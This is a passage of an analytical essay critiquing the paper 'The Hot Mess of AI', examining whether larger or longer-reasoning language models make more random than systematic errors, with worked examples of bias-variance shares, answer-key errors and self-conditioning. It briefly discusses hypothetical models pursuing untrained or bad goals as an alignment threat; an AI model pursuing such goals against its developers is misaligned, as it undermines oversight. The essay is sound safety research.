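| Llama 3 | No rise | Share tends to rise with size |

Accuracy improved strongly with size in all three families. Larger models do not always have a higher variance share on hard questions. The team reports only one exception, the Llama 3 result on MMLU, but it matters because there are only three families to compare.

The team tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on GPQA with a different prompt from the usual one. The usual prompt puts example questions, with answers but no reasoning, before the real question. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 copied this style and often answered without reasoning, which made them less accurate. Qwen3 didn't have this problem because it reasons in a separate block before answering. For the other two families, the team therefore removed the examples and just asked for step-by-step reasoning.

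This was a sensible fix, but it changes what the variance includes. On GPQA, Qwen3's variance includes disagreement between answers under different sets of worked examples. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 were given no examples there, so their variance comes only from the random choice of tokens. The trend has the same direction in all three families despite this difference, which is mildly reassuring. However, the levels can't be compared across families. Llama 3's two results can't be compared with each other either, because the prompt changed along with the benchmark.

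Unreadable answers also complicate the results. When Gemma 3 or Llama 3 gave no answer that the software could read, Hägele and colleagues recorded an equal probability for every option. On a question with four options, such a reply has a Brier error of 0.75, compared with 2 for a wrong letter, and a KL error of 1.4, compared with about 27.6. A model that produced nothing readable in 30 attempts at a question would have a variance share of exactly 0, because all 30 entries would be identical. If small models fail in this way more often than large ones, some of the rise in the share could come from better formatting. The researchers note that these entries affect the KL and Brier results differently, and that Qwen3 produced none.

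Larger models mostly appear to become more consistent outside the hardest group of tasks. RobertM counted the Gemma 3 lines and found that the random share of error fell with model size in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the hardest.

### The largest model decides which questions are hard

The hardest group contains the questions on which the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned longest. Hägele and colleagues had already found that models answer less consistently on questions where they reason for longer, so sorting by this model's reasoning length is likely to put the questions it answers inconsistently in the hardest group. A smaller model will answer some of the same questions inconsistently, but also others, many of which will be in the easier groups.

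This alone could make the share fall with size on easy questions and rise with size on hard ones. In the following invented example, two models each answer 100 questions. Each always gets 60 right, always gives the same wrong letter on 10, and splits its answers evenly between the right letter and one wrong letter on 30. The two models are equally accurate and equally consistent overall. The questions go into two halves according to the large model's reasoning length:

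| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half: questions with split answers | 12 | 6 |
| Easy half: questions always wrong | 4 | 7 |
| Easy half: accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Easy half: variance share (Brier) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hard half: questions with split answers | 18 | 24 |
| Hard half: questions always wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Hard half: accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Hard half: variance share (Brier) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
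| All questions: variance share (Brier) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two models behave the same way, but the way the questions were sorted into halves makes the larger model look more consistent than the small one on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones. Sorting them by the small model's reasoning length instead would have reversed the pattern.

Something like this may have happened in the GPQA results. When the team sorted the questions by each model's own reasoning length, the curves for small and large Qwen3 models almost coincided. When they sorted the questions by the largest model's reasoning length, the share in the hardest group rose with model size. The models and benchmark were the same, so the change in sorting may explain the difference. But the results don't strictly conflict, because a small, noisy rise could look like nearly identical curves on a wider scale.

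Two observations suggest that the effect is limited. Reasoning lengths are correlated across the Qwen3 sizes, so many questions would stay in the same group whichever model's lengths were used to sort them. Accuracy also improved fastest with model size in the hardest group. If that group consisted mainly of questions that trouble the largest model in particular, its lead over the smaller models should have been narrow there.

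One could test this with the models' existing answers by sorting the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length and recomputing the same lines. This sorting favours the opposite pattern, so if the share in the hardest group still rose with model size, the rise would be much harder to dismiss. Sorting by a model from another family, such as o3-mini on GPQA, would favour neither end of the range of model sizes.

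In their re-analysis, Graham and colleagues used the same grouping, taking the fifth of MMLU on which each family's largest model reasons longest. They too found a higher share at the largest size than at the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but four other measures of inconsistency fell in all three families.

### Small and large models may have learned differently

Comparing models of different sizes isolates the effect of size only if the models are otherwise alike. The Qwen3 models share an architecture, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways of completing their training.

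The flagship models went through four stages after their initial training on text. The first two stages developed their reasoning, and the other two added the ability to answer without it. To avoid running all four stages for every lightweight model, the developers used a method they call strong-to-weak distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the scores that a larger one gives to each possible next token. This method needed a tenth of the computing time.

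If the sizes in the experiment include both kinds of model, a line fitted across them mixes the effect of size with the effect of training. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the variance share. A distilled model learns its teacher's whole spread of probabilities, so its answers might vary on the same questions as its teacher's. It might also copy the teacher's style of reasoning without being able to carry it out, and so make erratic mistakes. Fitting the lines only to models that the developers trained in the same way would remove the problem but leave even fewer points.

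Distillation also weakens some of the evidence for the grouping. Reasoning lengths might be correlated across the Qwen3 sizes partly because the small models learned from larger ones how long to reason about different kinds of question. The correlation between models from different companies is better evidence that length reflects difficulty, since those models had different teacher models.

Hägele and colleagues have evidence that the benefit of size depends on training. They compared the accuracy of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models on GPQA. Accuracy rose more steeply with size in the reasoning versions than in the instruction-tuned ones. They suggest that reinforcement learning and model size multiply each other's effects. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because only the reasoning versions could work through the problem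 in text. The team scored the other two from the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. If some of the small models learned to reason by distillation, their training also differed from that of the large ones.

### The survey of intelligence and coherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay as evidence on how intelligence relates to coherence. Four of the survey's 15 subjects drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, totalling 60 entities. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Within each of three categories (living creatures, AI models and organisations), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

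Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the subjects his hypothesis, shuffled the initial order of the list for each person, and asked no one to rank both qualities. A subject who believed that clever things are a mess therefore couldn't make the two rankings fit that belief.

The survey is still very weak evidence about the errors of language models. It recorded impressions rather than measured behaviour, and the 11 raters, who came from one scientist's circle, may share the same preconceptions. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the word "coherence" in different ways.

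The instructions may have encouraged this. Raters had to judge how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's post objected that this wording mixes at least two ideas. Someone who wants many different things will score poorly on fitting a single goal, even if they pursue all of them efficiently, while someone who keeps making and abandoning resolutions will score poorly on not undermining themselves. If the raters were thinking of fit to a single goal, the survey may show only that more intelligent entities have more complicated goals.

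Hägele and colleagues inverted the survey's coherence ranking so they could present it alongside their other results. They called the inverted ranking "error-incoherence", the same name they use for the variance share. But the survey has no repeated attempts, no correct answers and no errors whose variance share could be measured. A university that ranks as incoherent because its departments disagree has nothing obvious in common with a model that answers B on one attempt and C on the next. RobertM called it unserious to present the survey alongside the machine-learning experiments. The survey was a reasonable way to come up with a hypothesis, but it adds almost nothing to the tests of that hypothesis.

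### What the two sides disagree about

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* states that larger, more capable models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM accepts that this is technically true but considers it selective. He argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. The main exceptions he lists are the small networks that imitate an optimiser and the hardest questions for Gemma 3 on the two benchmarks. He also mentions a comparison of Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the survival-instinct questions in a footnote, but sets it aside because it belongs to the work on reasoning length.

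Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments. In the paper's summary of the scale results, incoherence clearly rises with intelligence or size in the survey and the optimiser experiment, and only the Qwen3 results on MMLU are mixed. He concluded that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task. He called the link between length and random error extremely robust by comparison.

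Two of the three settings support the rise, but that count is misleading because those two are the least relevant to the question. One is a set of opinions, and the other measures differences between starting points in networks that always follow the same path from the same start. The third setting is the only one that repeatedly samples language models, and its results are mixed.

RobertM's count also has a weakness, which is that it gives each group of questions equal weight although models make most of their errors on the hard questions. The share can fall in every group and still rise overall. In an invented example, a small model has an error of 10 with a share of 0.20 on easy questions, and an error of 20 with a share of 0.50 on hard ones. Its overall share is $12/30=0.40$. A larger model has an error of 2 with a share of 0.10 on the easy questions, and an error of 10 with a share of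 0.48 on the hard ones. Its share is lower in both groups, but its overall share is $5/12\approx0.42$ because a larger fraction of its error comes from the hard questions. The fall in four of the five lines therefore doesn't show that the errors as a whole become more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues have since moved their wording closer to the critic's position. The paper uses "often" in a figure title and "sometimes" in the section heading, and their revised blog now describes the relationship between intelligence and the random share of error as inconsistent. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better. The Gemma 3 and Qwen3 results on hard questions give no sign that size reliably lowers the random share, even if every rise is treated as noise.

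Sohl-Dickstein argues that if size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, and longer tasks go with more random errors, then the errors of smarter models should become more random as people give them more complex work. This prediction requires people to raise the difficulty of tasks at least as fast as models improve. A question in the hardest group for one model may be easy for its successor, and on easy questions a smaller share of larger models' errors was random. None of the experiments on model size tests the prediction, because each compares different models on the same fixed set of questions.

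## Could the way the share is calculated produce these trends?

Larger models are usually more accurate, so if the variance share tends to rise with accuracy, it can rise with model size even while answers become more consistent. Graham and colleagues make this objection in an appendix, where they re-analyse the answers that Hägele and colleagues released. The objection is strong for the comparisons of model size on hard questions, but much weaker for the results on reasoning length, because there the share rises while accuracy falls.

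### What the KL decomposition does with single letters

In the size comparisons, each sample was a single letter, and every option it didn't choose counts as having a probability of about $10^{-12}$. Let $L=-\log 10^{-12}\approx27.6$, the log-loss of a wrong letter. Let $p_g$ be the fraction of samples that give the correct answer, and $p_m$ the fraction that give the plurality answer.

The average error is then about $(1-p_g)L$.

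The variance takes one more step. If a fraction $p_c$ of the samples choose option $c$, the average logarithm of that option's probability is about $-(1-p_c)L$. Turning this back into a probability gives $e^{-(1-p_c)L}$. Because $L$ is so large, small leads become enormous: with 30 samples, an option that is five votes ahead of the runner-up gets a value 100 times as large. The sum over all options, $Z$, is therefore close to the value for the plurality answer alone. The variance is $-\log Z$, which is about $(1-p_m)L$, and the squared bias is whatever remains of the error:

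$$\text{error}\approx(1-p_g)L,\qquad \text{bias}^2\approx(p_m-p_g)L,\qquad \text{variance}\approx(1-p_m)L.$$

If the plurality answer is correct, $p_m$ and $p_g$ are equal, so the bias vanishes and the share is close to 1, however rarely the model makes a mistake. If the plurality answer is wrong, the share is $(1-p_m)/(1-p_g)$, which is below 1.

Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original team's code. The KL shares below are theirs, and the other two columns follow from the same counts:

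| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | KL variance share | Brier variance share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each departs from its usual answer once in nine attempts. But the model that is usually right gets the highest possible share, while the one that is usually wrong gets 0.125. In the last two rows, the model that slightly favours the correct answer has a higher share than the one whose answers are spread evenly over the options.

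### From one question to a whole benchmark

Over a set of questions, the variances and errors are summed before dividing, and $L$ cancels:

$$\text{variance share}\approx\frac{\sum_i(1-p_{m,i})}{\sum_i(1-p_{g,i})}=\frac{\text{samples that differ from the plurality answer}}{\text{samples that are wrong}}.$$

A question that the model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the bottom of this fraction and nothing to the top.

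Suppose two invented models answer the same ten questions. The small model is always wrong on four questions (with the same wrong letter each time), always right on three, and right 70% of the time on the other three. On one pass through the questions, it makes an average of $4+3\times0.3=4.9$ errors, of which $3\times0.3=0.9$ are departures from its plurality answer, so its share is $0.9/4.9\approx0.18$. The large model is always wrong on one question, always right on six, and right 80% of the time on the other three. It averages $1+3\times0.2=1.6$ errors and $3\times0.2=0.6$ departures, so its share is $0.6/1.6=0.375$. The large model's share is about twice as high even though it changes its answer less often, with a flip rate of 0.06 against 0.09 for the small model.

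The large model differs from the small one in two ways, which move the share in opposite directions. It solves three of the four questions that the small model always missed, and this change alone would raise the share to $0.9/1.9\approx0.47$. It is also steadier on the three mixed questions, which lowers the share to 0.375. The first effect is larger, so the large model ends up with a higher share than the small one even though both differences are improvements.

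Graham and colleagues conclude that the ratio rises towards 1 as accuracy improves, and that this alone can produce the published trend with model size. That is possible, but higher accuracy doesn't always raise the share. If the small model had instead become fully reliable on its three mixed questions and learned nothing about the other four, its accuracy would have risen from 51% to 60% and its share would have dropped to 0. The direction depends on which errors disappear first. The Qwen3 results include both cases, since accuracy improved with size in every group of questions but the share fell on the easy ones.

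### Would another way of scoring avoid the problem?

Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with the Brier decomposition, which uses an ordinary mean and so doesn't jump to the plurality answer. This result is a good response to the objection about the geometric mean. In the table above, the model with four correct answers out of nine has a Brier share of 0.58 instead of 0.997.

The Brier share also depends on accuracy. Take a model that answers a four-option question with a single letter each time and is correct with probability $p$. If all its wrong answers are the same letter, the Brier share is exactly $p$. If they are spread evenly over the three wrong letters, it is $(1+2p)/3$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the share must lie between 0.70 and 0.80, so accuracy almost determines it. For the two invented models, with one wrong letter per mixed question, the Brier share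 rises from 0.13 to 0.30, so changing the decomposition doesn't remove the effect.

One could also reply that the main results for the commercial models use stated probabilities, which does make the jump smaller. Suppose a model puts 91% on its chosen option and 3% on each of the other three. If it chooses the correct option in eight samples out of nine, its KL share is 0.67 instead of 1.000. If it chooses the same wrong option in eight out of nine, its share is 0.10. The difference between a usually right and a usually wrong model is still large.

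More importantly, this reply defends the wrong experiments, because the commercial models played no part in the comparisons of model size.

### Separating accuracy from consistency

The dependence on accuracy has an exact form if each answer counts simply as 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, with squared error. For a single question, the variance share then equals the success rate, as it did for a single unit test. For a set of questions with average accuracy $m$, the formula from the software experiment can be rewritten as

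$$\text{variance share}=m\,(1-\rho).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same question, calculated over the whole set. It is 1 if the model gets every question either always right or always wrong, so one attempt perfectly predicts the next. It is 0 if every question has the same success rate, so failing the first attempt makes failing the second neither more nor less likely.

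The correlation $\rho$ is close to what people usually mean when they ask whether a model's errors repeat, and to what the co-author's suggested name, "cross-sample error-consistency", describes. The variance share is the accuracy multiplied by $1 - \rho$, so if two models have the same $\rho$, the more accurate one has a larger share.

For the small model in the example, $m$ is 0.51 and $\rho$ is 0.75, which gives a share of 0.13. For the large one, $m$ is 0.84 and $\rho$ is 0.64, which gives 0.30. These match the Brier shares because the model only ever chose one wrong letter on each question. The share grew by a factor of 2.3, with the rise in accuracy contributing a factor of 1.6 and the lower correlation a factor of 1.4. So accuracy explains somewhat more than half of the increase in this example, and the rest is a real change in how the errors are distributed.

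The same calculation could change how we read the results on hard questions. If accuracy in the hardest group rose from 40% to 60% between a small and a large model, while the share rose from 0.30 to 0.33, the correlation between attempts, $\rho$, would have risen from 0.25 to 0.45. The larger model would be "more incoherent" by the published measure, although its errors had become more repeatable. Something like this may have happened in the real data, where accuracy rose fastest in the hardest group and the rise in the share was noisy. The answers are public, so anyone can check by computing $\rho$ for each model size.

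### Four other measures of consistency

Graham and colleagues didn't compute this correlation. They used four more familiar measures, which give the following values for the two invented models:

| Measure | What it measures | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | How widely the answers spread over the options, in nats | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Self-disagreement | How often two samples of the same question differ | 0.13 | 0.10 |
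| Flip rate | How often a sample differs from the plurality answer | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Lapse rate | How often the model is wrong on questions it usually gets right | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The first three ignore the answer key. Only the lapse rate needs to know which answer is correct.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The same was true on the full GPQA benchmark and on its hardest fifth.

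The two teams agree about most of the numbers but disagree about which of them should be called incoherence. Two of the four measures are closely related to the original paper's variance term. For one-letter answers, the KL variance is about $L$ times the flip rate, and the Brier variance is the same as self-disagreement, apart from a small correction for the number of samples. A falling flip rate therefore means that variance falls as models grow. Hägele and colleagues had already reported that variance on hard questions shrinks more slowly than bias, so variance's share of the error can rise even while both fall.

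Graham and colleagues also describe the original paper as claiming that coherence degrades with model size, but its abstract says only that the effect of scale depends on the experiment. Their re-analysis finds that larger models in these three families give more consistent answers to hard multiple-choice questions, which counts most strongly against the claim if "coherence" is taken in its ordinary sense.

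The alternative measures also change with accuracy. A model that guesses among four options has a flip rate near 0.75, and almost any model that knows something about the subject will have a lower one. If the smallest models in the comparison are close to guessing on the hardest questions, a fall in the flip rate may reflect little more than the larger models knowing more of the answers. Like the variance, the flip rate also rises and then falls as models go from mostly wrong to mostly right on a question.

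The fall in the lapse rate is harder to dismiss in this way. As a model improves, questions it used to get wrong join those it usually gets right, many with success rates only a little above half. These additions raise the lapse rate. Since the rate fell anyway, the larger models must have become more consistent on the questions they already usually got right, or their success rates on the new ones must have quickly risen well above half.

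Two details weaken the comparison. The reported falls compare only the smallest and largest model in each family, so one unusually erratic small model could account for a whole family's result. The appendix also doesn't explain how the measures treat replies without a readable answer, which Gemma 3 and Llama 3 sometimes produced. If an unreadable reply counts as a separate answer, a small model with poor formatting will look inconsistent even if its answer never changes. Qwen3's results don't have this formatting problem.

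### Is the share still a fair description of errors?

Hägele and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the appendix, but a defence can be put together from their earlier writing. They meant the share to describe the make-up of the errors that remain, not to measure how often a model changes its answer.

On that reading, the strange-looking scores in the first table are reasonable. When a model is right in eight samples out of nine, a second or third attempt would probably expose its errors, but when a model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, repetition will mostly confirm them. The flip rate is 0.11 for both models, so it doesn't help someone who has just received a wrong answer and wants to know which of them it came from.

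Sohl-Dickstein defended the same idea on LessWrong. A critic had asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost entirely "incoherent", should reassure anyone. He replied that this would be much better than the reverse. He said that if such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a bad goal.

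He also accused the critic of confusing the overall error rate with variance's contribution to it. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce the error rate but put no meaningful pressure on variance's share of it. The two are hard to separate under the formula $m(1-\rho)$, because anything that raises accuracy also raises the share unless the correlation between attempts rises enough to compensate. Efforts to reduce the error rate therefore indirectly affect the share.

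The same problem affects the claim in the team's blog post for Anthropic that a ratio separates the type of error from its rate. When every answer is scored as either right or wrong, bias and variance cannot change independently of accuracy. The highest possible share is then 0.30 for a model with 30% accuracy and 0.90 for a model with 90% accuracy.

The defence therefore works for describing one model's errors on one set of questions, but not for comparing models of different accuracy. The paper uses the share for such comparisons, calling it a comparable measure across error levels and capabilities. The shares of 0.18 and 0.375 each correctly describe what went wrong in their own case, but the rise from one to the other doesn't show that the larger model is "more of a hot mess".

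A fairer comparison could match the models on accuracy. For each model size, researchers could choose a set of questions on which the average accuracy is, say, 60%, and compare the shares on those sets. The larger model would then face a harder set, which would suit the original question because people give harder work to better models.

### Does the objection reach the results on reasoning length?

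Graham and colleagues re-measured consistency by model size only. Whether their objection carries over to the other results depends on what happened to accuracy in each. The last column below gives the direction in which accuracy alone would push the share, with the correlation between attempts unchanged:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Measured share | Push from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with longer reasoning, against those with shorter | Lower | Higher | Down |
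| Longer attempts at the same question, against shorter ones | About the same | Higher | None |
| Higher reasoning budget (o3-mini and o4-mini) | Higher | Slightly lower | Up |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Higher | Lower | Up |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Higher | Higher, but noisy | Up |

The last row is the only one where the share moved in the direction that the change in accuracy alone would move it. In three of the other rows it moved the opposite way, so the underlying change in how errors repeat must be larger than it appears from the share.

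On GPQA, both the share and the error rise with reasoning length, so the variance does too. In the one-letter format, the KL variance is roughly proportional to the flip rate. Qwen3's flip rate on GPQA, one of the measures used against the size result, therefore also rises with reasoning length.

For a similar reason, the way the share is calculated does not explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer half has about the same accuracy but a higher share, so it must have more variance.

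A commenter on LessWrong thought the length result was trivially obvious. The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that nothing suggests consistent misalignment should grow with difficulty, so random error must make up a larger share of the total. But this assumes that the additional mistakes are random. If the models had firm misconceptions about the harder questions, they would have repeated the same mistakes.

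This shows that the rise isn't a by-product of how the share is calculated, but difficulty still confounds the comparison between questions.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key could also shape the trends, because they make a reliably correct model look biased.

Errors in the answer key don't affect the variance, because neither $(1-p_m)L$ nor the Brier variance depends on the correct answer. These errors change only the bias, and therefore the total error by which the variance is divided.

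Let $E$ be the rate of real errors in a group of questions and $k$ the fraction of questions with a wrong key. If the model always gives the true answer to the questions with wrong keys, the measured share is

$$\text{measured share}=\text{true share}\times\frac{E}{E+k}.$$

When real errors are rare, even a few wrong keys make a large difference. The next table takes an invented benchmark in which 2% of the keys are wrong in every group, and the true share is 0.60 for every model and every group:

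| | Real errors | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, small model | 10% | 0.50 |
| Easy questions, large model | 2% | 0.30 |
| Hard questions, small model | 60% | 0.58 |
| Hard questions, large model | 30% | 0.56 |

The wrong keys create two false trends: the share appears to fall with model size on easy questions, and for each model it appears to rise from easy questions to hard ones. As with the flawed software tests, this could make the link between length and random error look steeper than it is. It wouldn't affect the conclusion that Qwen3's flip rate rises, as long as that conclusion rests on the variance, which doesn't use the key.

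A wrong key probably does less harm on hard questions, partly because real errors are common there and partly because a model that is unsure of the answer will sometimes pick the letter that the key wrongly marks as correct. If the model gives the true answer in 60% of its samples and the wrongly marked one in 40%, the KL share for that question is $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$. The share would have been close to 1 with the right key, and 0 with the wrong key if the model had reliably given the true answer.

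Wrong answer keys and the effect described in the appendix's objection could together produce the whole published pattern. On hard questions, larger models solve many problems that smaller ones always get wrong, which removes bias and raises variance's share of the error. On easy questions, a fixed set of wrong keys may keep bias from falling while variance continues to shrink, so the share falls. The larger model changes its answers less often in both cases.

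This explanation is an inference from the formulas. Neither team recomputed the shares with corrected answer keys, and misconceptions shared by models of every size would produce the same data. To tell the two explanations apart, subject experts would have to check the easy questions on which the largest models' answers almost never vary and almost never match the key.

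## Why might randomness build up over a long chain, and what removes it?

Hägele and colleagues suggest two reasons why the random share of error grows as models reason longer or take more actions, but they did not investigate either by experiment or in theory. One is that language models are dynamical systems, which are hard to turn into optimisers. The other is that variance accumulates over a long chain unless something corrects it. Systematic errors accumulate too, and in the simplest case they do so faster, so accumulation alone may not explain why the random share grows. Other researchers have found that an early mistake can make later ones more likely, although reasoning models often recover. Averaging several samples reliably removes random error, but it is rarely possible once a system acts on the world.

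### Why optimisers are hard to build

A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its current state by some rule, which may include chance. For a language model, the state is the text so far. For an agent, it also includes whatever the agent has changed, such as files. An optimiser is a dynamical system that moves towards the same target wherever it starts, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

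Hägele and colleagues point out that optimisers of a fixed goal have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random has probability zero of being one. They add that a larger model can do more things, so there is more behaviour to bring into line with a single goal.

But systems with almost any useful ability, such as translating French correctly, also have measure zero, and training produces them anyway because it doesn't pick systems at random. Hägele and colleagues conclude only that making a model act as an optimiser takes considerable effort, and that we shouldn't expect it to be easier than training in other properties. This is a reason not to take coherence for granted, but it doesn't predict whether the random share of error will rise or fall as a chain gets longer.

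### What happens when noise simply adds up

The suggestion about accumulating variance is easier to check with a small model. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step pushes the result away from the target by a fixed amount $b$, which is the same in every run. Each step also adds a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of all the others. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{bias}^2=b^2T^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\sigma^2T,\qquad \text{variance share}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+b^2T}.$$

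Variance accumulates as the number of steps $T$ grows, but its share of the expected squared error falls. With a drift of $b=0.1$ per step and random deviations with standard deviation $\sigma=1$, that share is 0.99 after one step, 0.50 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. This is because random deviations partly cancel, while the drift adds up in the same direction. If a bookkeeper rounds every invoice down slightly and also makes random typing errors, after enough invoices the total will be wrong mainly because of the rounding.

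For the share to rise, variance has to grow faster than squared bias. One possibility is that random deviations persist. Suppose each run also has a drift of its own, perhaps because of an early choice of method, and these drifts have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across runs. The formula becomes

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2T}{\sigma^2+(b^2+\tau^2)T},$$

which approaches $\tau^2/(b^2+\tau^2)$ in a long chain. With $\tau=0.2$, the deviations at any two steps of the same run have a correlation of only about 0.04, but the share after 1,000 steps is now 0.80 instead of 0.09. Persistence stops the share from collapsing, though it still doesn't make it rise.

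Amplification can. If a run's deviation from the average path grows by 1% at every step, because each departure leads to further departures, the variance is $\sigma^2(a^{2T}-1)/(a^2-1)$ with $a=1.01$. This eventually outgrows any steady drift. (If the drift grew by 1% per step as well, the share would settle at about 0.33.)

The share can also rise without persistence or amplification if the systematic error doesn't accumulate. A model that misreads a question at the start may be off by the same amount however long it goes on. The following values all use $\sigma=1$:

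| Assumption | 1 step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift of 0.1, independent noise | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| The same, with a persistent random drift in each run | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Steady drift, random deviations growing by 1% per step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| No drift, but a fixed systematic error of 10 from the start | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Steady drift, each step first removing a tenth of the distance to the target | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

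In the bottom row, pulling the result back towards the target reduces the total error after 100 steps from 200 to about 6, but raises the random share from 0.50 to 0.84, because the correction reduces the drift even more than the noise. Whether a correction lowers the random share therefore depends on which part of the error it reduces more.

We can't tell from the published results which row is closest to a real model, because they split error into bias and variance only for final answers, not for intermediate steps. On GPQA, both bias and variance are larger on questions with longer reasoning. This is evidence against a fixed systematic error being the whole explanation, although question difficulty may account for the pattern.

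### Answers on a bounded scale

Accumulated noise can throw a running total off by any amount, but its effect on a multiple-choice answer is limited. When a model answers a four-option question with a single letter, the Brier error is at most 2 and the variance is at most 0.75, which occurs when the samples are split evenly over the options. At worst, the noise erases everything the model had worked out, leaving a random guess with a Brier variance share of 0.5.

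Suppose the model has a small chance at each step of losing track of its reasoning, after which it guesses the answer. On a question it would otherwise always get right, the share of error that is random starts near 1, because the rare errors are all random, and falls towards 0.5 as the chain gets longer. On a question it would otherwise always answer with the same wrong letter, the share starts at 0 and rises towards 0.5.

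In a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the joint share would rise from 0.14 when a tenth of the runs have lost track of the reasoning to 0.45 when half have. Accumulation alone could therefore produce the published trend on a bounded scale. It would also lower accuracy, from 48% to 38% in this example. Attempts at the same GPQA question that happen to be shorter or longer are about equally accurate, so losing track of the reasoning can't be the only difference between them.

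### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how mistakes build up in tasks with many simple steps. They begin with the standard assumption that each step succeeds with the same probability $p$ and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $T$ steps is then $p^T$, and the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ has about

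$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 69 steps about half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 693.

This assumption doesn't explain a rising variance share either. If a task counts only as solved or failed, the share on that task equals the success rate, as it does for a single unit test, so it would shrink towards 0 as the task got longer and nearly every run failed.

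The experiment tested whether the error rate stays constant. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed and the words supplied the plan, so any error had to come from carrying out the steps.

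The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All except the smallest model in each family handled the first turn almost perfectly. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on single turns also declined, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

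To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an invented history containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the text mattered. Accuracy dropped further as the proportion of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. This may happen because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

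Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added mistakes to that history.

Self-conditioning could plausibly make random deviations persist. Two runs may differ at first only because one contains a slip, which then makes further slips more likely in that run. However, the experiment measured accuracy, not the spread of the final totals, so it doesn't show what happens to the variance share.

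It also may not apply to the models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may direct a model towards getting the task right instead of continuing the pattern. The setup may also have helped, because it removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked on each new turn without referring to their old answers.

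A single long chain is different because the model still reads its earlier steps as it continues. The coding runs with Sonnet 4 also differ, because the model reasoned only in its first message. If reasoning protects a model from its own mistakes, Sonnet 4 had less protection in those runs.

To see whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory task, the researchers read failed runs that another team had annotated. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appears in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping tasks of WebShop and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. They made these judgements by hand, from notes describing agents that repeated earlier mistakes. An agent that falls into the same loop on every attempt would also fit that description, but its failures would count as bias.

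### Failed branches in a chain of reasoning

Single chains of reasoning show a similar effect. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each chain into a diagram of steps and mark the steps in abandoned attempts. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of a chain's steps that were marked.

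Chains with a lower fraction of failed steps were more often correct than other chains for the same question, for all ten models and on both datasets. Shorter chains were also more accurate for most models, but this link was less consistent. Most models were sampled at four different temperatures, so part of the difference between chains may come from how random the sampling was.

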